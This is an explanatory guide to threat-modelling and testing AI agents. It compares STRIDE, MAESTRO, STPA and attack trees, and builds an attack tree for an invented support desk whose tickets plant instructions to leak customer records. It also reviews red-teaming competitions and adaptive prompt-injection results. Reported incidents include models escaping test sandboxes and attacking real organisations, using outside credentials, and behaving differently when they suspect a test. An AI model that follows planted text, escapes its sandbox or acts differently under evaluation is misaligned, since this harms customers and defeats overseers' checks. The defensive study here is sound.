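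STRIDE is the easiest of these to adopt. *TRACE* (2026), which compares existing methods before proposing a new one, credits STRIDE with covering conventional components completely with little effort. But STRIDE depends on the quality of the diagram and has no built-in way to rank the long list of threats it produces. A team that applies it to one component at a time can also miss an attack like EchoLeak by approving each component separately. Schneider points out that applying STRIDE to the whole path reveals such an attack, so the problem is partly how people use the method.

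The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and memory poisoning. It gives a team standard names for its findings and points to recommended defences. A team can go through the list quickly at the end of a review to find risks it missed. The list is weaker as a starting point, because a reviewer can tick off "tool misuse" without asking which tool could be misused or whose text could cause the misuse.

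The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO divides an agent system into foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans an agent's code. TITO took about three seconds to find nine threats in a sample agent with five kinds of tool. It also linked some of them into a path from a user's message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and send data out.

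Reading the results takes people much longer. The program produced 204 recommendations for another agent of moderate complexity. The program covers only the first three layers, because the others depend on things the code alone doesn't show. Leath and Huang describe their own tool and don't report how many threats it missed.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compares STRIDE and MAESTRO more directly. Its researchers used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for letting agents pay on a user's behalf. They then had an AI tool apply STRIDE to five versions of the system. STRIDE covered 32 of the 48 threats, 13 of them only partly, and added no new ones. It did best on attacks that pass off an action as someone else's, finding eight of nine, and worst on failures that hide who was responsible, finding three of seven.

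The researchers scored STRIDE against a list made with MAESTRO, so the comparison favours MAESTRO and can't show what MAESTRO missed. Two outside specialists confirmed that the 16 missing threats were valid and separate from the others. But the researchers ran the tool only once for each version, and a person using STRIDE might have done better or worse. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that STRIDE alone leaves gaps in an agent's threat model.

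### Schneider's zones, hostile personas and attack trees

Schneider's method focuses on how an attack spreads. It divides an agent system into five zones: input, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents. Reviewers place each component in a zone, list the ways an attacker could get text into it, and trace a specific attack scenario from one zone to the next. At each step they ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what would happen if that protection failed.

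To find good stories, reviewers describe unwanted users as carefully as a product team describes its customers. Schneider takes this idea from the software researcher Jane Cleland-Huang and extends it to the agents themselves. Reviewers describe two hostile versions of each agent, one that pursues harmful goals of its own and one that an outsider has turned against its users. They then write a goal for each persona in a fixed form: "As a <persona>, I want to <goal>, so that <impact>."

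One such story for the support desk might be "As a customer, I want the agent to send me another customer's record so that I can find out where that person lives." Reviewers who use this form have to say who would do this and why. If they can't think of anyone, Schneider considers the story "usually not a threat, just a worry". This is a sensible filter for attacks, but reviewers should not use it to dismiss accidents, which nobody intends.

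Reviewers turn the most serious stories into attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps it requires. They label each step with the matching OWASP risk and look up possible defences. They then ask what would happen if someone bypassed each defence, set it up wrongly or knew about it in advance. Schneider wants at least two independent controls on every high-priority step. Finally, reviewers check whether any session has all three features of the lethal trifecta, and whether the review has covered MAESTRO's seven layers.

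Schneider also compares the defences with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. In May 2026, OWASP identified eight areas where the standard didn't require, or only partly required, a defence that the Top 10 recommends. The July release filled some of these gaps, but it still didn't require a kill switch for a compromised agent. A company that worked only from the certification list could therefore pass its audit with an attack path still open. Schneider recommends keeping the attack tree as the main record and using the standard to decide what evidence an auditor will need.

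The work seems manageable for a small team. Schneider suggests drawing the zones in a day, holding a first workshop within a week and finishing a first tree within a month. The method comes from professional experience, not an experiment, and Schneider sells reviews that use it. A 2024 study cited by Schneider found that practitioners understand and accept trees of this kind, but that doesn't show that the trees help them find more threats.

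### Looking for harm without a failed part

The six cyber security agencies recommend a safety engineering technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for agents. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA attributes accidents to inadequate control over a system rather than to a chain of broken components. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, and look for control actions that could be unsafe. They then work out why those actions might occur and write requirements to prevent them.

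Doshi and colleagues adapt these steps to agents. They ask what each person affected by the agent values, and treat the opposite as a possible loss. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleague an e-mail that reveals the reason. The agent has permission to read the calendar and send the e-mail, nobody has attacked it, and both tools work as intended.

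A search for attackers could easily miss this. In the STPA approach, an analyst starts with the user's privacy and identifies actions that could harm it, which leads to a requirement to include only essential details in notices. Doshi and colleagues turned such requirements into precise rules and tested them in a small formal model. The analysis software quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model lacked the rules, but once they were added, it found none among the sequences of actions it checked. The researchers had not yet built the rules into a working agent.

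The same approach reveals a different problem at the support desk. Suppose two customers have the same name and the agent looks up the wrong one. It drafts a reply with the wrong person's address, and the support worker sends it because the draft looks normal. The worker is supposed to control what leaves the company, but the screen doesn't show whose record the agent used. Showing the customer number beside the draft could fix this, though none of the lists of attacks would have led a reviewer to it.

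*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive, so for a support desk it makes sense to apply it to only one or two serious losses. An agent that controls machinery or medical records would justify a full analysis.

Most companies could reasonably combine STRIDE for the ordinary components, attack trees for the worst outcomes, and the OWASP list as a final check. This is a judgement based on what each method is designed to find, since the studies don't compare all five methods on the same system.

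### Reviews drafted by AI

A language model can read the same documents as a human reviewer and list threats in minutes. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited.

The clearest result comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026), which compared threat modelling tools on two deliberately insecure applications with 70 known flaws between them. The researchers' own AI tool, ThreMoLIA, described threats that covered 65 of the flaws, while Microsoft's older STRIDE-based tool covered 39. One of the applications was a bank with an AI customer support service. ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all ten flaws in that service, and the Microsoft tool found none.

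The score of 65 combines two runs on the bank, while the Microsoft tool ran once. The score also counts only the known flaws a tool found, so it doesn't drop when the tool lists irrelevant threats that someone has to read. More documentation didn't always help. On the bank, the AI tool found 46 of 63 flaws from the diagram alone, 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. Combining the results of the last two runs raised the total to 58, so a company that uses such a tool should run it several times.

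Other studies are less favourable. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. Newer models would probably do better.

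A model may also find a threat and then underrate it. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave lower risk ratings on average than human experts. A company that uses such ratings to decide what to fix first could leave a serious problem until later.

The coverage studies mostly score a model against threats that somebody had already listed. They give little evidence of whether it would notice an assumption that nobody at a company had written down, such as that only staff act on the contents of a ticket. For now, the best use of AI is to draft the list of assumptions, while people decide which ones are false and what would follow. *ThreatForest* (2026), which generates attack trees, similarly offers its output as material for existing reviews.

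The reviewing program needs a review too. If it reads the support desk's tickets or wiki pages, text in them could cause it to omit a threat from its report. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses this kind of problem by applying STPA to an AI analysis tool, and derives 29 principles for the tool and the software around it. A simpler precaution is to give the reviewing model no tools and only documents that outsiders can't edit.

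### An attack tree for the support desk

For their first tree, the reviewers at the invented company choose the goal of making one customer's ticket cause another customer's record to leave the company. To keep the tree small, we assume that customers can't view their tickets online and that ordinary code sends the shipping tool only a parcel number, which leaves three ways for the record to get out.

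**Goal: another customer's record leaves the company. All of these must happen:**

- The agent follows an instruction in the attacker's ticket.
- The agent reads another customer's record.
- The record gets out in at least one of these ways:
  - The agent e-mails it to an address that the attacker chose.
  - The agent puts it in the reply, and a support worker sends the reply to the attacker.
  - The agent puts it in the address of an image or other link in the reply, which loads automatically and sends the address to the attacker's server.

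In symbols, with T for the ticket's instruction, R for reading the record, and E, D and L for the e-mail, the drafted reply and the link:

goal = T and R and (E or D or L)

The company first considers removing the agent's right to send e-mail, which the agent doesn't need. This makes E impossible, but the attacker can still use D or L. If the company instead removes the agent's access to other customers' records, R becomes impossible and the attacker can't reach the goal, regardless of the rest.

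| Change to the design | E-mail to any address | The reply itself | Link that loads automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open | Open |
| Remove the right to send e-mail | Closed | Open | Open |
| Stop links from loading automatically | Open | Open | Closed |
| Remove access to other customers' records | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The support worker's check protects against some attacks better than others. A careful worker may notice a stranger's address in a reply, but the link can load as soon as the worker opens the draft, which sends the record out before the worker can reject the reply.

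Removing the agent's access to other customers' records would also prevent it from leaking them through a route the reviewers had overlooked. For example, if a developer later let the agent send free text to the shipping company, the agent would still have no other customer's record to send. The change introduces a new assumption, that the company using the agent correctly identifies who sent each ticket. If an attacker can submit a ticket in another customer's name, the agent will open that customer's record as part of its normal work. The agent can also still read other customers' tickets, which may contain private details, so those tickets need their own attack tree.

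Van hamme and colleagues reached a similar result for a developer who lets the agent OpenClaw answer customers' e-mails. In their scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the agent sends out other customers' records by a command, by e-mail or through an image link that loads automatically. They considered running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection. The sandbox blocked the command but not the e-mail or the image link, so the risk stayed at nine, the highest score on their scale.

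They calculate the score by rating each route as low, moderate or high. An attacker will choose the easiest route, so they take the highest rating within each requirement. Every requirement has to succeed, so they then take the lowest of those results:

likelihood = the minimum across requirements of (the maximum across routes)

In an example with invented ratings for the support desk, T, R, e-mail and the link are all rated high, and the reply is rated moderate because a worker reads it. Since T, R and the easiest way out are all high, the overall likelihood is high. The impact is also high, so the risk is nine. Removing e-mail leaves the link, so the risk stays at nine. Blocking the link as well leaves only the reply, which reduces the risk to six. If limiting access to the records makes R low, the risk falls to three even with all three ways out open.

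Removing e-mail leaves the attacker with two routes instead of three, but the score doesn't reflect this improvement. Van hamme and colleagues therefore also count all the remaining routes, and they warn that their formula may underestimate the risk from several moderate ones. The ratings are expert judgements. In *Beyond the Mandate*, eight raters matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, which shows that people can apply such scales consistently. That makes the scores easier to compare, but the raters could all be wrong about how often an attack would work.

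### Signs of a poor review

A poor review often lists only threats that everybody already knew. If another company could put its name on the report without changing anything else, the reviewers probably worked from a checklist and never traced a path through this system. Such a report typically lists "prompt injection" as a single item. At the support desk, the reviewers would need to distinguish a ticket that causes a refund from one that changes another ticket, because different people have to fix the two problems.

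A review that finds no false assumptions is also suspicious. A well-designed agent might pass a thorough review, but then the report should name the control that stopped each attack. If that control is usually an instruction to the model, the reviewers didn't apply the rule of assuming that the attacker fully controls the model.

Findings without an owner are likely to stay unfixed, especially when they cross several systems. The refund path at the support desk involves the agent's developers, the administrator of the service account and the owner of the payment system, and each could reasonably expect one of the others to act. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to define who owns the risks of their agents. For this finding, the report should name one person who can remove the agent's right to issue refunds, and give a date by which that person must do so or explain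 why not.

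## Testing the assumptions on the running system

The invented company can remove its agent's right to issue refunds without first proving that a ticket can trigger one. The payment system's settings already show that nothing would stop such a refund, so a test would only delay the repair. Live tests are worth the effort where the documents may be wrong about the system, for instance about what an account can do, or where the answer depends on how the model behaves.

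Quick tests with definite answers should come first, because they can make slower ones unnecessary. Testers begin by checking what the agent's account can do, without involving the model. If the payment system refuses refund requests from the account, for example, the four new pairs in the refund row of the company's table no longer matter, however the model behaves. Testers then plant text in the agent's sources to see how the model treats it, and finally watch the agent do ordinary work with no attacker.

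### A copy with marker data

Testers need a system where a successful attack does no damage. At the support desk, they copy the running system with the same model, instructions, tool descriptions and permissions, but fill the copy with invented customer records. The copy's payment system records refunds without paying them, and its mail server keeps every message instead of sending it.

Each invented record contains marker data, such as an account number that appears nowhere else. After each run, ordinary software searches the e-mails, drafts, link addresses and calls to the shipping tool for these markers. If it finds one, the testers know which record leaked and how, without relying on the agent's report of what it did.

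The copy also depends on the trust assumption that nothing inside it can reach the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which this was false. The instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Trying to open an outside web page from the test environment before starting the model would probably have revealed the error.

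The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed the fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts where Claude also turned out to have had access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Isolation can also fail without a configuration error. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. InfoQ (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and were taking a cybersecurity benchmark at the time. A simple connection test would probably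 not have revealed the flaw, so a test copy should contain no real customer data or working passwords, even if it passes every isolation check.

### Permission tests without a model

A permission test is a short script that logs in as the agent, tries each action the agent should not be able to perform, and checks whether the system refuses it. The test doesn't involve a model, so the result doesn't depend on chance or on how a prompt is worded.

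At the invented company, the script makes six calls to test all the excess access the reviewer found earlier. It opens a ticket the agent isn't answering, changes that ticket, opens another customer's record, issues a refund, e-mails an outside address and reads an unrelated wiki page. All six calls succeed, which confirms that only the model's behavior can stop a ticket from leading to these actions.

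A refusal needs more checking than an acceptance, because an expired login or a wrong address in the script would make every call fail. The script should also make a call that the agent is allowed to make, to check for such faults. It should run from the agent's machine, since some systems accept requests only from certain places. Testers should also call each tool directly with forbidden values, because a tool may have its own credentials and succeed where the agent's account would fail.

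Permissions can also keep working after an administrator removes them. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that some systems check permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. To check for this, testers can withdraw a permission while the agent is running and then repeat a call that needs it.

These results are definite, but they apply only to the system the script called. The copy may have different settings from the real system, so testers should repeat the calls on the real system in a harmless form, for example by refunding one penny to a customer account the company created for testing.

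### Tests with planted text

Permission tests can't show whether an agent will misuse a permission it needs for its work. The support desk's agent has to read the wiki and write drafts, so permission checks won't stop it from copying a confidential page into a reply if a ticket tells it to. To test whether it would, testers put a marker in a wiki page, plant a request for the marker in a ticket, ask the agent for an ordinary draft, and check the draft for the marker. They repeat this for each source the agent reads, because a model may treat a tool's results differently from a customer's message.

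The testers should decide before the test what counts as a successful attack. If the agent sends a refund request to the payment system, that should count even if the agent then reports it to the support worker, because the money would already be gone.

Tests that plant text in messages also need a comparison group of the same messages without that text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an e-mail assistant messages claiming it had permission to send a reply, and near-identical messages without that claim. The user had authorised only reading tasks, so the assistant should have sent nothing. With Llama 3.3 70B, it sent an e-mail in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. A tester who looked only at the first group would have blamed the claim for a fault that occurred almost as often without it.

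Some of the planted text should be false data rather than instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that false data can also make agents act wrongly, and they found critical flaws of this kind in coding and web-browsing agents already in use. At the support desk, a ticket could contain a false statement about an order and no command.

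### Results of two large competitions

In a red-teaming exercise, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan has run two large public red-teaming exercises on agents, with support from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second.

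| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Attacks | Through the chat or planted text | Planted text only |
| What counted as success | The agent broke its rules | In most scenarios, the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user |

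In the first competition, planted text succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat. In the second, where all attacks used planted text, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The whole drop can't be attributed to better models, because the competitions used different scenarios and different methods for counting successes and calculating rates. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, finds the same difficulty in comparing studies of prompt injection.

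Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5. Their success rate was low, but they still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

These rates could be too high or too low for the support desk, depending on the attacker and the damage. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that consist of one planted message. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it. For a company worried about refunds, the more relevant figure is how often the agent carried out the harmful action, concealed or not. The most resistant models, such as Opus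 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the support desk's testers send the agent 300 tickets with planted instructions and it follows none of them. If the attacks' true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

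Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds, as in the earlier example of a thousand tickets. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Attacker's chance with 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.8% |
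| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5% |

The last column shows the worst case that the test does not rule out, and the true risk may be far lower. But to rule out that worst case by testing alone, a company would need to run thousands of trials for each pair of source and action, and repeat them whenever it changed the model.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 different tickets and send each one ten times, the ten copies will probably produce similar results. The testers may then learn little more from the 300 trials than they would from 30, and the limit could be as high as 10%.

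A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to the sort of text the testers planted. A real attacker can study a failed attempt and write a better one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured the effect by having a model attack an e-mail assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacking model had the assistant's instructions and could revise its message after each failure, with up to 45 messages for each of 150 scenarios. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for fixed messages.

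If each of the 45 messages had had an independent 0.67% chance of working, the attack would have succeeded in only about 26% of scenarios. The attacker's first message alone worked in 61.4% of cases, so the extra attempts were not the main reason for the difference. The attacker wrote much better messages than those in the fixed set, and a company's testers may do no better than the fixed set.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass published defences that did well against fixed attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that some of these defences had reported an attack success rate of zero. An attacker could also refine a message on another agent, then send the company's support desk just one ticket. In the second competition, messages that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

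Repeated attempts don't always help an attacker as much as the formula predicts. manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* cites Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. One attempt succeeded 8% of the time, and unlimited attempts succeeded 50% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten would be enough to pass 50%, and unlimited attempts would always succeed. Apparently, some scenarios resisted every attempt while others were easy to break. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one scenario, which is another reason to test each pair separately.

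Published attack success rates also need a clear unit, such as per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on Anthropic's newer model in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed only 0.41% of the time.

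### Whether better models will solve the problem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Their example is an e-mail that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, and only the approval is in doubt. An agent that believes such claims will sometimes pay a liar, but if it ignores them, it will refuse people who do have approval.

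The proof compares a situation in which the approval is genuine with one in which an attacker has invented it. The agent has the same information in both, so it must act with the same probability, p, in each. It therefore obeys the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

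Whether an agent will face such a pair depends on what it can check, so the proof doesn't show that every agent will. If someone writes in a ticket that a manager approved a refund, ordinary code can look up the approval, and the two situations no longer look the same. A customer's claim that a parcel arrived empty is much harder to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

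However, there is good evidence that newer models resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. The 0.41% rate in coding tasks compares with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

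Even Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results show some improvement between models. The messages written to beat Sonnet 4.6 worked on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% of cases but on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the 96.7% success rate may be too high for a current agent.

These findings are consistent with the argument. Better training can make a model ignore more of the messages that would have fooled its predecessor, but it doesn't give the model a way to check whether a parcel was empty. The support desk can use the test results to choose between models, but they are a poor reason to give the agent more rights.

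### Ordinary tasks with no attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is trying to mislead it. To test for this, the support desk's testers give it ordinary tickets, including some where a tool is broken or a customer's details are missing. They also leave something useful but off limits where the agent can find it, such as a marker password on a wiki page, and check whether the agent uses it.

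Some of these failures come from unclear instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran 100 scenarios in which a colleague's e-mail contained one request the user had authorised and another that required writing to an outsider without approval. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. An instruction to the model can reduce mistakes considerably, but reviewers shouldn't count it as protection from an attacker.

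Judging what to leave out of a reply can also be difficult. In *How agents fail*, manqingliu reports a personal test of 17 scenarios in which Sonnet 4.6 passed all four prompt injection scenarios but only two of the five that tested its judgement about what to include in its output. The sample is too small to estimate rates reliably, but it shows how an agent could pass an attack test and still leak information during routine work.

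Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits an agent's access, and in November 2026 published results on how its models behaved in it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
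|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The difference between the first two is too small to matter, but Mythos 5 did this about twelve times as often. A company that tested its agent with one of these models would have learned little about how the agent would behave with another.

Models with a lower rate of misuse may still leave their sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although once outside they misbehaved much less often than earlier models. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rates would be lower on a typical day at a support desk. But an agent that gets stuck and finds a password may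 use it to get outside its sandbox.

More extreme conditions produced more serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary office work.

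Anthropic says that behaviour like that in its own four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. That seems reasonable, but the incidents did make the company less certain. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

### Models that recognise a test

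A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, because it might act differently with real customers. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its 3.1% rate is therefore less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

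Agents can learn a lot from their surroundings. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. It still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. A support-desk customer called "Test User 7" would reveal the test much more easily, so the markers should look like ordinary names and account numbers.

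A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, as Anthropic's models may have done in the four incidents. But that belief doesn't fully explain their behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Permission tests avoid the problem because they involve no model. In the other tests, testers can count the runs in which the model mentions being tested, although it may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose the support desk's agent leaks nothing in 300 runs but mentions a test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 runs are reasonable evidence of how it treats real customers, so its leak rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs counted.

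## Removing, limiting or accepting each assumption, and keeping the list current

The company behind the invented support desk now knows which of its assumptions are false and which have merely survived testing. It has four choices for each one:

- Remove the access that makes the assumption matter.
- Enforce a limit outside the model, in ordinary code that applies whatever the model decides.
- Watch for violations and respond to them.
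- Accept the assumption and name the person who answers for it.

Limiting and watching are both forms of what MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) calls mitigation, but a limit stops a harmful action while an alert only reports it. The options here leave out transferring the risk to someone else, which helps less with an agent. An insurer might cover the losses from a leaked customer record but couldn't undo the leak.

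Removing an assumption should come first because it works even if an attacker fully controls the model. The support desk's agent never needed to issue refunds or send e-mail, so the company gives it a separate account without those rights. The company then doesn't have to predict what text in a ticket could prompt a refund. Access that the agent needs for only some tickets is harder to deal with.

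### Permissions that end with the task

The agent needs to read only one customer record at a time. A permanent permission can't limit it to the right record, because that record changes with every ticket. Instead, the company can have ordinary code look up the customer who sent each ticket and issue a new credential that opens only that ticket and that customer's record. The credential expires when the agent saves its draft. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends using credentials that expire with the job instead of permanent ones.

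The code has to choose the customer before the model reads the ticket. If the agent could request a credential by naming a customer, text in a ticket could make it name the wrong one. The main drawback is the engineering work. An old database may not accept such narrow credentials, and the company would then need a small program in front of it to check each request. Speed is no obstacle, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checked its tokens in microseconds.

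A narrow credential is useful only if something checks it at every call. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario, a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up, and the company's agent stores the resulting authorisation decisions for reuse. An attacker then takes over the component. The takeover doesn't make the stored decisions expire, so the agent still relies on them and can call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time.

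If the company checked every request against a central policy, it could withdraw its approval at once, although somebody would still have to notice the break-in. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software built this way, in which the model can only propose an action, and the program around it decides whether to carry it out and records the decision. They state that this does not formally guarantee safety. For example, a rule that lets the agent save a draft will also let it save one that contains false information.

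### Rules about what the agent has read

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, meaning that it enforces central rules the agent cannot change. An ordinary permission check depends on who is making a request and what they want to do. SEAgent's checks also depend on where the agent's information came from.

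SEAgent relies on labels that someone first assigns to every tool: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted or personal. As the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases, and searches it for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks any path from an external tool with untrusted output to a tool that writes or executes and is at least moderately sensitive. In two sets of tasks, the rule check took less than six milliseconds on average.

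On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, SEAgent reduced successful attacks from 39.14% to zero. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, it lowered the share of correct tool calls from 72.97% to 68.29%. The drop came from tasks with two tools, where the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, while results on the other tasks improved. Ji and colleagues did not report false alarms for this version of the test, so the loss may come from SEAgent's memory component instead of its rules.

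In another version, Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms. Both times the agent had consulted Wikipedia, whose output they had labelled untrusted, and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. This would stop the alarms, but it would also reopen a path from strangers to a patient's health data, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. The label is itself a trust assumption, so a company that changes it to stop an alarm should add that assumption to the list.

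SEAgent has other gaps. It allows any action that no rule covers, its labels don't change while the agent runs, and it assumes the tools come from a trusted supplier. At the support desk, someone might label the ticket database as local because it runs on the company's own machines. The rule about external tools would then not apply to any of the tickets, even though strangers write them.

### Separating the reader from the actor

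A developer can also split an agent in two. One agent reads outside text but has no tools that could do harm, while the other has those tools but never receives the text. In the strictest designs, the second agent gets no information about what the first one found, so the system can summarise an e-mail for a user but cannot choose an action based on what the e-mail says.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading agent pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. A number can't hold an instruction, and the developer has vetted every item on the list. In their online shopping agent, the reading agent gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The acting agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews,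 but not the text of the reviews.

In tests of the method on agents for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs, no planted instruction succeeded. The shopping and scheduling agents remained as useful as before, but the bug-fixing agent fixed far fewer bugs. People explain bugs in ordinary language, and much of the explanation is lost when the agent reading it can pass on only categories, file numbers and line numbers. Developers also have to design the permitted values for each task and run at least two agents.

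The method doesn't stop false values that are in the correct form. A seller could still raise a product's median score with fake reviews. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of actions before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to let their daughter through the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. Text planted in the message supplied the attacker's ID instead. The agent followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. Where a company has its own record of a value, such as the daughter's ID, ordinary code should check the agent's value against that record.

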